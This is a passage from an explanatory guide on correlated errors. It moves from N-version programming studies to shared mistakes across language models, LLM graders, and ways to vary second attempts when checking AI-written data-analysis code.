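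In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority's output. Engineers intended this to make software more reliable, on the assumption that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven programmers each wrote a version from the same requirements, and each version went through a million tests.

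Knight and Leveson ran an experiment in which programmers separately wrote versions of the same program, so they couldn't have copied one another's mistakes. Several versions still failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, though only "for the particular problem that was programmed for this experiment". The engineer Jack Ganssle quotes this passage on his blog.

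According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), a few kinds of fault caused most of the joint failures. Programmers with similar training or reference materials tend to misread a requirement the same way. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) also points to ambiguous requirements and common ways of designing programs.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson describe their work as a test of one hypothesis, that versions fail independently, so the experiment doesn't show that extra versions are useless. Les Hatton later found that several versions could improve reliability even if they didn't fail independently.

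### Errors that language models share

Language models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and four options per question, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

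Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A newer second model may therefore make fewer errors than an old one, but its remaining errors may be more like the first model's.

These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often both are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure that also reflects this. It is the share of cases with at least one model wrong in which both give the same wrong answer. In the table of two analysts, this share is 1% with independent errors and 29% with shared ones.

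Asking many models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. A user wouldn't know in advance which model that was.

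The pattern also appears in forecasts, where answers aren't limited to a few options. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3. But a single surprising event can make all forecasters wrong, and calculations have no close equivalent.

None of these three studies measured errors in data-analysis code. Two models that make unrelated coding mistakes will seldom reach the same wrong total, because so many totals are possible. They are more likely to make the same specification error, because there are only a few plausible ways to interpret the task. In the analysis of returned items, for example, a second model could easily have counted units too.

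Shared errors also matter when one model grades another. Kim, Garg and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, using the grader's own answers as the key. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers wrong. A user who asks a second AI "Is this right?" could run into both problems.

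### What to change in the second attempt

A second attempt can reveal only errors that it doesn't repeat, so it matters what the user changes.

| Second attempt | What a different result can reveal | What both attempts still share |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same code again | Random variation, or missing files and packages | Every choice in the code |
| Give the same model the same prompt | Choices that the prompt left open | The prompt, the data and the model's habits |
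| Have the model use another programming language | Coding slips and different default settings | The data and usually the interpretation |
| Give the prompt to another company's model | Habits of one model | The prompt, the data and common misreadings |
| Have a person start from the question and original sources | Missing data and unsuitable definitions | Any misleading source that both use |

Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, tested the effect of repeating a prompt. They gave six models the same task ten times with each combination of settings, for 480 attempts in all. The models had to combine 12 yearly files of government appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, calculate how often departments reappointed people, and test whether this rate was related to the number of appointments.

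Results varied even with identical settings, including a temperature of zero, which is supposed to make a model's output as predictable as possible. The estimates fell into clusters, apparently because the models made different choices about how to sort records, how to handle missing values and which records to include. Most attempts found no significant relationship, as a human analyst had, but a few could have led to the opposite conclusion.

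Repeating a prompt is therefore an easy way to find out what it fails to specify. If three of ten scripts subtract returns from sales, the shop manager learns that "sales" is ambiguous. But if all ten ignore returns, the manager learns only that the model consistently interprets the word that way. Averaging the results or taking a majority vote doesn't solve this. When the models' reappointment rates differed from the human analyst's, they were nearly always too low, so more attempts would not have cancelled out the error.

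Redoing a calculation in another programming language can reveal faults that come from the software. Suppose some of the shop's orders have no price. In Python, the pandas average skips these orders without a warning, while R's ordinary average returns a missing value unless the user tells it to skip them. The difference would make the manager ask about the missing prices. But a translation of the existing script will probably keep its specification errors, so it is better to start again from the question and the data, as Kohler and colleagues' agents did. The agents wrote all their code in Python, although none of the original papers mainly used it.

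Switching to another company's model removes some of the habits that repeated attempts by the same model share, and Cui and Alexander recommend using models from at least two providers. Having a person return to the original sources is a stronger check, though it didn't at first protect Straus from the mistake about Imperial County.
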